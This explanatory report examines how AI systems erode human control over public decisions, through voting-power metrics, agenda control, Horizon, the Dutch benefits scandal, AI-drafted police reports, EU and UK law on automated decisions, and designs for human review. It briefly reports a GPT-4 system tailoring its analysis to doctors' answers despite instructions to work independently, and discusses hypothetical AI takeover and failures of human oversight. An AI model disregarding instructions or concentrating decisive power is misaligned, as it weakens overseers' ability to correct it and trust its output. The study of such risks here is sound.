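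Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Simulation is safer where the AI prevents serious errors, because turning it off during real work could harm patients. But real work is a better test of whether the forms, phone numbers and passwords still exist.

The agency should also test its contracts, because its right to leave a contract is only formal authority if it cannot read its own records without the vendor's software. It could ask the vendor for a complete copy of the claims history, time how long the copy takes to arrive, and have its own staff open the copy and use it to decide ten claims.

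## How can control pass to a system while people still sign the decisions?

Case officers can keep their skills and sign every decision, yet have little say in what their agency decides. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the US policy research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure how much say people have left. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. They look at which members can together determine the outcome, and how that changes when AI systems join the process.

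### Who can settle a decision

In social choice theory, a coalition is any set of decision-makers, from one member to the whole group. It is *decisive* for option *x* over option *y* if the group chooses *x* over *y* whenever every member of the coalition prefers *x*, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

Suppose three officers, A, B and C, settle disputed benefit claims by majority vote. Any two of them can decide a claim, so the minimal decisive coalitions are AB, AC and BC. The coalition of all three is also decisive, but it isn't minimal because any one officer could leave without changing the result.

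The agency then replaces C with an AI system, gives it two of the four votes, and requires three votes for a decision. A and B have only one vote each, so they can no longer decide a claim without the AI. Either of them needs only the AI's agreement to decide one. If the agency later gives the AI a third vote and still requires three, the AI can decide every claim alone.

| Arrangement | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | People in each minimal coalition |
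|---|---|---|---|
| Three officers, two votes needed | AB, AC, BC, ABC | AB, AC, BC | 2 |
| Two officers, AI with two votes, three needed | A+AI, B+AI, A+B+AI | A+AI, B+AI | 1 |
| Two officers, AI with three votes, three needed | AI, A+AI, B+AI, A+B+AI | AI | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems. The example shows why an agency would need more than one metric. The number of decisive coalitions goes from four to three and back to four, although the people have lost all control by the end. When the AI arrives, minimal coalitions still have two members, so the change is visible only in their composition, as each now contains one person instead of two.

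The AI also has more power than its share of the votes suggests. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often a winning coalition would lose if a particular member left. When the AI has two votes, all three winning coalitions would lose without it, while only one would lose without A and only one without B. The AI therefore has three-fifths of the voting power with half the votes.

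Agencies rarely give software a vote, but a workflow rule can have the same effect. If a payment needs both a passing score from the system and one officer's signature, the minimal coalitions for paying are again A+AI and B+AI. The officers can block a payment if both refuse to sign, but they can't make one without a passing score. If the officers and the system deadlock, Denise Harker, the benefits claimant, doesn't get paid.

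### How people lose influence

According to Moon and Boudreaux, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. *Human disenfranchisement* means fewer people take part in decisions, as when C leaves and no person replaces her. *AI enfranchisement* means AI systems gain decision-making power, as when the agency gives the software two votes. *AI agenda control* means people keep all the votes, but AI shapes which options they vote on.

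In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive coalition contains a minimal one, so nobody can decide anything without all of this coalition's members. People outside it have no influence. In the last row of the table, for example, the AI is the coalition's only member.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not be able to leave such a state. The AI systems would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. These are predictions about a hypothetical future that other writers call gradual disempowerment, and the coalition mathematics doesn't prove them.

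A single minimal coalition can also be harmless. If C retires and the agency requires A and B to agree on every claim, AB is the only minimal coalition, and both members are people. An agency that checked only for a single minimal coalition would raise a false alarm here, so it also needs to check the coalition's members.

### Setting the agenda

Agenda control is power over an outcome gained by choosing which options or facts the decider sees. Suppose 1,000 people apply for five hardship grants, and an AI system passes ten of the files to three officers, A, B and C, who hold all the votes. Any two officers can still settle any choice among those ten, as they could before the AI arrived, but the other 990 files never reach them.

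However, the filter has reduced the officers' options from about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five winners to 252. The system has rejected 990 applications without a vote, and it can also influence which of the other ten win. If it sends the officers five strong applications and five from plainly ineligible people, they will almost certainly pick the five strong ones and believe that they made the choice.

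The order of votes can decide an outcome even when people see every option. Suppose the three officers must choose one office to inspect. A prefers Leeds, then Cardiff, then Derby. B prefers Cardiff, then Derby, then Leeds. C prefers Derby, then Leeds, then Cardiff. Different majorities prefer Leeds to Cardiff, Cardiff to Derby, and Derby to Leeds. If the officers vote on two offices first and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, provided everyone votes for their real preference. Software that sets the order of the votes would therefore determine the result without having a vote itself.

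Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes because people don't know about the options AI has excluded. Clerks and managers have always had this power, but one clerk's habits affect one in-tray, whereas an AI system can filter the files for every office in the country in the same way. Officers may have a right to open the other 990 files, but that makes little difference if they have no reason to pick any particular one.

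### Horizon

Software can gain this kind of influence without being AI. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office from 1999, was a conventional program that recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. In 2015 a fault recorded a single £8,000 delivery of cash to a Scottish branch four times, so the accounts wrongly showed £24,000 missing.

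Around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted over such shortfalls, according to Lloyd's Press Association report *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison, and some killed themselves. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* counts more than 700 wrongful convictions between 2000 and 2015. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

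People made every formal decision in these cases. Investigators accused the subpostmasters, prosecutors charged them, and judges and juries convicted those who did not plead guilty. But the cases depended on evidence from Horizon, and neither the accused nor the courts could examine how the system had produced it.

But the software did not have full control, because the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine it. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Solicitors Journal describes how the Post Office knew of faults that branch staff could not see and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Control over the data had passed from subpostmasters and courts to Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was also the prosecutor, and a count of human and AI votes would not show this.

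### The presumption that computers work

A change in the law made Horizon harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used a computer's records as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, a public body. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the repeal and began its Horizon prosecutions in the year the repeal took effect.

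Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but a subpostmaster had to do so by finding a fault in software that belonged to her accuser. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system.

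The convictions had causes besides the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no rule about computers can stop a party from misleading a court. Section 69 was also weaker in practice than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's tills had been working, and held that no computer expert was needed.

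Even so, a prosecutor who has to show that a system works must at least look for evidence that it does, and the defence can then question that evidence. The ministry accepts that changing the presumption could help defendants challenge computer evidence. But it is concerned that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, and it suggests that text messages may need different treatment from software-generated evidence.

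Reform has been slow, and the plan ministers discussed in March 2026 would keep the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of House of Lords proceedings, shows Baroness Chakrabarti proposing on 11 February 2026 to bring back section 69, then withdrawing the proposal in the hope of a compromise. By 10 March the discussion had moved to changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. In Parallel Parliament's record of that debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence.

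AI makes the presumption harder to defend, because an AI system can work exactly as its makers intended and still give a wrong answer. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, told the government that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for systems that produce probabilities. In the United States, a federal committee has proposed a stricter approach. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that the committee's draft Rule 707 would require AI-generated evidence presented without an expert witness to meet the reliability requirements for expert testimony.

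### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved a system that learned from data, but people caused much of the harm without it. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had made small mistakes, such as not paying all of their share of the childcare costs, and the authority told them to repay a whole year's benefit or more. The debts often reached tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

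In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a risk model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data.

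This was agenda control, since the model selected whom to investigate and officials decided what to do about them. It was also partial control over interpretation, because an official who opens a file labelled high-risk is already looking for something wrong. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) uses the term "unauditable authority" for cases in which opacity, the number of decisions and barriers to access together overwhelm oversight. The officials who reviewed these applications faced at least the first of these. The EU's Court of Justice later recognised a similar problem in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

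The results of using a model of this kind can also appear to confirm its choices. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% of each group's applications contain errors. Officials check 500 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, and find 50 errors in the first and 10 in the second. A model that counts unchecked applications as correct would learn that the first group makes five times as many errors, and would direct officials to that group again.

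However, the rule that turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt involved no AI. Officials interpreted the law as requiring full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court supported that interpretation until October 2019. In 2014, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childcare agency, which it suspected of fraud. AI did not cause that decision either. Some parents were in trouble years before the risk model existed.

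People kept control over how harshly to treat mistakes, and they used it badly. A perfectly accurate model would have sent even more parents with small mistakes to officials who demanded all the money back. Replacing the model with random checks would have ended the discrimination in selection, but each selected parent would still have faced the same repayment rule.

### When AI writes the record

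AI can influence a decision even earlier by writing the record that people later rely on. Draft One, a product of the US police supplier Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model then drafts the police report. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it. Prosecutors may use the report to decide on charges, and defence lawyers may use it to question the officer in court.

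In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. The office mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who signed such a report would be responsible for the mistake, even though the software had made it.

When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025, the tool did not keep a draft after an officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Since January 2026, California has required its police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, state on the report that they used AI, and record who used it and which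 footage it drew on.

Suppose a police report states that a driver "refused" to get out of his car, but in the recording he asks why he should. If the officer testifies that the software chose the word, the software's draft can show whether she is right. The recording can show that the word was misleading, but not who introduced it or what the officer saw outside the camera's view.

Keeping drafts doesn't ensure that officers read them. To find out whether they do, a police force would have to compare a sample of signed reports with the recordings.

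British police plan to use AI to select and summarise records. In a criminal case, the prosecution must disclose material that could weaken its case or help the defence. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case contains over 4 million documents, and officers must write a summary of every file that could be relevant. In July 2026 the government accepted proposals to let software identify, sort and compile such files. PoliceAI, a new national centre, will also pilot tools that write the summaries, with the aim of using them in all police forces in 2027.

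At one minute per document, one officer would need nearly 40 years of full-time work to read 4 million documents. Without AI, officers would realistically run a few keyword searches and leave a great many documents unread, so AI may well find more of the material that helps the defence. But it would also make fewer choices visible. Defence lawyers rely on the summaries to decide which documents to request. If a summary of an engineer's email leaves out a remark about a software fault, the kind of evidence Horizon's defendants needed, the lawyers may never ask for the email.

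Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reports that experts expect the reforms to change the contest between prosecutors and defence lawyers. An AI summary is easier to check than a report whose draft no longer exists, because the police still have the original document, but someone has to know which of the 4 million documents to open.

### Votes are easier to count than influence

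An AI system can decide every claim without having a vote. If A, B and C decide claims by majority vote, and A and B always follow the system's score, C can't change the result. The minimal coalitions on paper are still AB, AC and BC, so they don't show the system's influence. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics are therefore only as good as the information about who influences whom in practice, which an agency's rules don't contain.

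An agency could estimate the score's influence from its own decisions. Harker's agency treats claimants with 50 points or more as eligible, and a claim with 49 points is probably very similar to one with 51. If officers refuse 95% of claims at 49 and 10% at 51, the score determines the outcome of those claims almost regardless of the rest of the file. This test works only near the threshold and can't detect documents that the system left out of every file.

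Boudreaux suggests tracking other signs: how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These would be useful, but override rates, like approval rates, mean little unless the agency knows how many errors remain.

People can exercise control by following good advice. An officer who lets software add up a claimant's payslips gains time to read the medical evidence, and she keeps control as long as she can catch and correct a wrong sum. Boudreaux says his agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he could not build before. He also writes down his own ideas before he asks a model, because he worries he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

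Counting the share of decisions an AI makes can exaggerate how much control people have lost. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) models a person and an AI system who share control of each action according to how much they disagree. It scores disagreement from 0 to 1 by comparing how likely each of them is to choose each action. When disagreement is in an intermediate range, the person acts with a probability equal to the score. At a score of 0.3, the person acts 30% of the time and the AI 70%. The AI acts more often when the two would probably do much the same thing, so its larger share reduces the person's influence relatively little.

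But this arrangement needs an estimate of what the person would have chosen, and the AI may already have influenced that choice. An officer who has read only AI summaries for two years will probably disagree with the AI less often. The AI would then get more of the decisions, even if the officer was right to disagree in the past.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using social choice theory to give society collective control of AI systems. Harker's agency, for instance, could let claimants, doctors and officers vote on how much weight the scoring system gives to different kinds of evidence. Officers might then follow the score more often, while people had more say in what it measured.

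Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. Requiring at least one person in each decisive coalition would be too weak, because A+AI and B+AI both meet that requirement even though the two officers can decide nothing without the system. A stronger rule would require at least one decisive coalition made up entirely of people. A and B could then pay Harker's claim despite a failing score, though they could overrule the system only on files that reached them.

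## What does the law require of the human in the decision?

European law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so a person's signature can change which law applies to a decision without changing the outcome. Courts and regulators therefore have to work out how much the person who signed must have done. If very little is enough, an institution can leave its decisions to software and stay within the law by paying someone to approve them.

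### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan has such effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition, so an institution can break the law even if the person affected never objects.

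An institution may still leave such a decision entirely to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The institution may base an automated decision on health records or other sensitive data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

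The GDPR doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned institutions against fabricating human involvement. They wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The guidelines influence regulators but don't bind courts.

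Article 22 also gives institutions a reason to add a weak reviewer. Its right to human intervention applies only if no human was properly involved in the original decision. An agency that has a hurried officer sign each refusal can argue that Article 22 no longer applies, which would leave claimants with whatever ordinary appeal exists.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The 2023 case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. This private credit agency compares people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary by the legal scholar Nathan Genicot. SCHUFA described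 its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret as business information. It also said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the consumer's score was too low.

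Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated, and it affected OQ significantly because the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The score was therefore a decision in its own right, and SCHUFA could lawfully produce it only under one of Article 22's exceptions.

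Under this reasoning, the bank employee's actions did not matter. Nobody at the bank helped calculate the score, so a signature on the refusal could not make the score less automated.

People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it, and the court also wanted to close a gap in that protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that a company can't withhold this information simply by claiming trade secrecy. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

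Genicot welcomed the SCHUFA judgment but pointed out that it makes a score's legal status depend on what the buyer does with it. The same score counts as a decision if one bank refuses everyone below a threshold, but may not if another bank treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA has to give people certain information before it processes their data, and at that point it may not know how a bank, landlord or employer will use the result. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision as a possible solution. US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however lenders use them.

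The judgment doesn't settle how much reliance on a score is too much. It covers a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers, but whether it covers one that refuses 70 is unclear. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that loan officers rely too much on the score, since they may agree with it because it is accurate. Comparing decisions on applicants just above and just below the bank's threshold would help, as it would for benefit claims.

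The test does separate control from accuracy, though. A lender that draws strongly on a score is in the same legal position however accurate the score is.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of circumstances in which institutions may make solely automated decisions. It would also have let an institution treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

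EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording might have changed little by itself, because it still allowed these decisions "only where" one of the existing exceptions applied. The contract rule matters more, because a bank with enough staff to assess loans could rely on the contract exception to have a machine decide instead, without asking applicants for consent.

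Member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have changed the text several times. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the first compromise draft had dropped the change to Article 22. By 22 June the change had returned in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appears to restore the language of a right but keep the new contract rule, at least in its explanatory text.

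The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its position. A draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a change.

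### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The GDPR's test is whether a person was involved in a decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates the system that person works with and the organisation that employs them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, score people's credit or form a safety component of a product such as a medical device.

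Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
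- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows some exceptions for police and border authorities.

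These duties cover more of what a person needs for effective authority than Article 22 does. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to notice and correct errors, and it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Its provision on automation bias is especially weak, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that warnings don't reliably prevent the bias. A stop button also has limited value to an agency that can't process its claims without the system.

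The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment also weakened a general duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI. Governments and the Commission must now help organisations develop that understanding.

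Systems already on the market before the new dates face looser rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, explains that the duties will apply to an older stand-alone system only if someone substantially modifies it after 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without meeting the requirements of Article 14.

Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, but law firms differ on which systems this deadline covers. Cooley lists it as the new date for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Orrick mentions it alongside the rule for older systems, as the original Act did. If it covers only older systems, as seems more likely, a benefits agency that introduces a new system in 2028 will have to comply immediately.

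### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

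The new definition makes it harder to count a token signature as human involvement, but the Act also loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions. Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to make most of these decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The old rules still apply, mainly to decisions that use health records or other sensitive data.

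California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more specifically. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

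From 1 January 2027, businesses that use this technology for important decisions must notify people beforehand, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. In many cases, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but apply only to certain businesses, not to public agencies.

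Of these definitions, California's is the easiest to check, because an auditor can ask whether the reviewer opened the file and understands the score. It leaves out the time and standing that a reviewer also needs to have effective authority. The Polish job-centre advisers had formal authority to override, but their managers discouraged them from using it. California's wording doesn't make clear whether such formal authority would be enough.

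### Denise Harker's claim under each law

Suppose the officer handling Denise Harker's disability claim sees only "42: not eligible" and signs 200 refusals a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, the officer has a little over two minutes for each.

| Law | How it would probably treat the refusal | What Harker could demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated | Human intervention if a law authorises the refusal; otherwise the refusal is unlawful |
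| EU AI Act | High-risk system with poorly supported oversight | An explanation of the system's role, even though an officer signed |
| UK Act of 2025 | Solely automated, for lack of meaningful involvement | Much the same as under Article 22, because the claim uses health data |
| California's rules | Automated by their definition, but they don't cover a public agency | Nothing under these rules |

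Harker has two arguments under Article 22. One is that the 2018 guidelines require the officer to consider the relevant data, and the officer didn't. The other is that the score itself was the decision, as in SCHUFA, because officers refuse nearly everyone below 50 points. The second argument is strongest if an outside company calculates the score. If the agency calculates it, Harker can ask the agency to explain both the score and the refusal, so a court has less reason to treat the score as the decision.

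If Harker wins either argument, the agency will need a law that authorises automated refusals and allows it to use her medical records for them. Her consent would be a poor substitute, because she can't freely refuse if she needs the money. The Omnibus proposal on contracts wouldn't affect her claim, because a state benefit isn't a contract.

Britain may already have such a law. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. The agency would still have to show a substantial public interest in using health data this way, and offer Harker the safeguards. She could then ask for a person to look at her case, an option most Americans in the Johns Hopkins survey wanted.

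The AI Act would not by itself reverse Harker's refusal. A regulator could find that an officer with two minutes for each claim lacks the necessary support, even if her screen has a good override button. If the agency already uses the system, it probably has until August 2030 to fix this.

All of these tests work less well when the officer is conscientious. Suppose she spends half an hour on Harker's claim, understands the score and often overrules it, but the system has given her only eight of the thirty documents and a summary that leaves out "on a good day". Her involvement is clearly meaningful in the ordinary sense, but she could still refuse Harker because of what the system left out. California's requirement to review other relevant information might help, if it means information the system didn't show her. The SCHUFA reasoning addresses what happens before the human decision, but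 it depends on lenders following a score. This officer often overrules the score, and a selection of documents doesn't recommend an outcome for her to follow.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some demanded meaningful human input. All relied on people to catch an algorithm's errors, and Green found little evidence that people could do so reliably.

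Green's more serious charge is that the policies, besides being ineffective, make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that could not defend a scoring system on its merits can point to the officer who checks each score. When something goes wrong, the officer can take the blame for a mistake she had no realistic chance of catching, while the managers who bought the system and the company that sold it escape responsibility.

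In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from the COMPAS program when sentencing, although the program's maker kept the formula secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and relied partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the score. If judges tend to follow such scores despite warnings, that freedom is a weak reason to allow a secret formula in sentencing.

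Green would put the burden of proof on institutions. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The agency could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. Harker's agency, for example, would have to test whether its officers catch the system's errors in the time they have. If they didn't, it would need a better form of review or a different way to decide claims.

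A defender of oversight rules can reply that approving a system doesn't settle an individual case. A scoring system may deserve approval because it decides 98% of claims correctly, but the other 2% of claimants need someone with the power to change the result. A legal right to human review also gives them something to enforce. Article 22 is vaguely worded, but OQ won her point in court because it existed, and judges could then interpret it more strictly. Institutions make bad judgements too, as the Dutch repayment rule shows.

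This reply is a good reason to keep the individual right, but it doesn't answer Green's main point, because he objects to using untested oversight to justify a system, not to human review itself. A claimant can have the right to a reviewer while the agency is barred from citing that reviewer as proof of safety until it has tested her work. Testing will also give a fairer picture of human review than Green's evidence alone, because people who miss errors under one arrangement may catch more under another.

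The AI Act moves slightly toward Green's position. Before first using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, describe their plans for human oversight and notify a regulator of the results. But the assessment doesn't require them to test that oversight, and the public has no vote on the plans. Harker's agency could complete the assessment without finding out how many wrong scores its officers catch.

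## Which forms of human review work?

If an agency's tests show that its officers miss most of its AI system's errors, it can change how they review. It can have them decide before they see the system's score, explain the score to them, plant errors to keep them alert, give them fewer cases, add reviewers, or hold officers responsible for the results. Researchers have tested some of these designs much more thoroughly than others, and they have mostly measured how accurate the final decisions were, not how many of the AI's errors people caught.

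### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In judgement-first review, an officer records her own decision before the system shows her its score. She therefore doesn't start from the system's answer, which reviewers tend to leave unchanged. The agency also gets a record of what she would have decided on her own.

There is some evidence that people follow wrong AI advice less often when they make their own decision before seeing it. Romeo and Conti describe two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, in which 80 and 160 people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutes and tested several ways of making them think harder, including having them decide first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong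 advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less because they took more effort.

Deciding before seeing an AI's analysis may not make decisions more accurate overall. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis and revising their answers. They took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. The differences in final score and time could both be due to chance, although the AI-first group did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

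The AI scored nearly 90% by itself, so doctors who relied on it usually benefited. This means the trial provides little evidence about how many of a less accurate system's errors either group would have caught. Doctors who made their own decision first then pasted their answers into the AI, which seems to have adapted its analysis to them despite instructions to work independently. An agency should not show the officer's answer to the system until the system has produced its own.

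A recorded judgement is also a safeguard only if the person who made it is willing to defend it. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When the two differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if they were most confident. An officer who can't assess a back injury will probably write down a guess and then abandon it. An officer in a hurry may type "refuse" every time to see the score.

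### Explanations

An explanation shows a reviewer why the system gave its answer, so that she can spot bad reasoning. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Some explanations made the bias worse. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

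Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. In an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions, mainly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. With a link to the sentence in Denise Harker's benefit claim about walking 200 metres "on a good day", the officer could check the summary in seconds, which a chart of how much each factor contributed to her score of 42 would not allow.

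Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to verify more. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose job candidates with an AI's help, and those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. But thorough people may be better at choosing candidates anyway, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned people to check more. The kind of checking also matters. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment missed hidden faults because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

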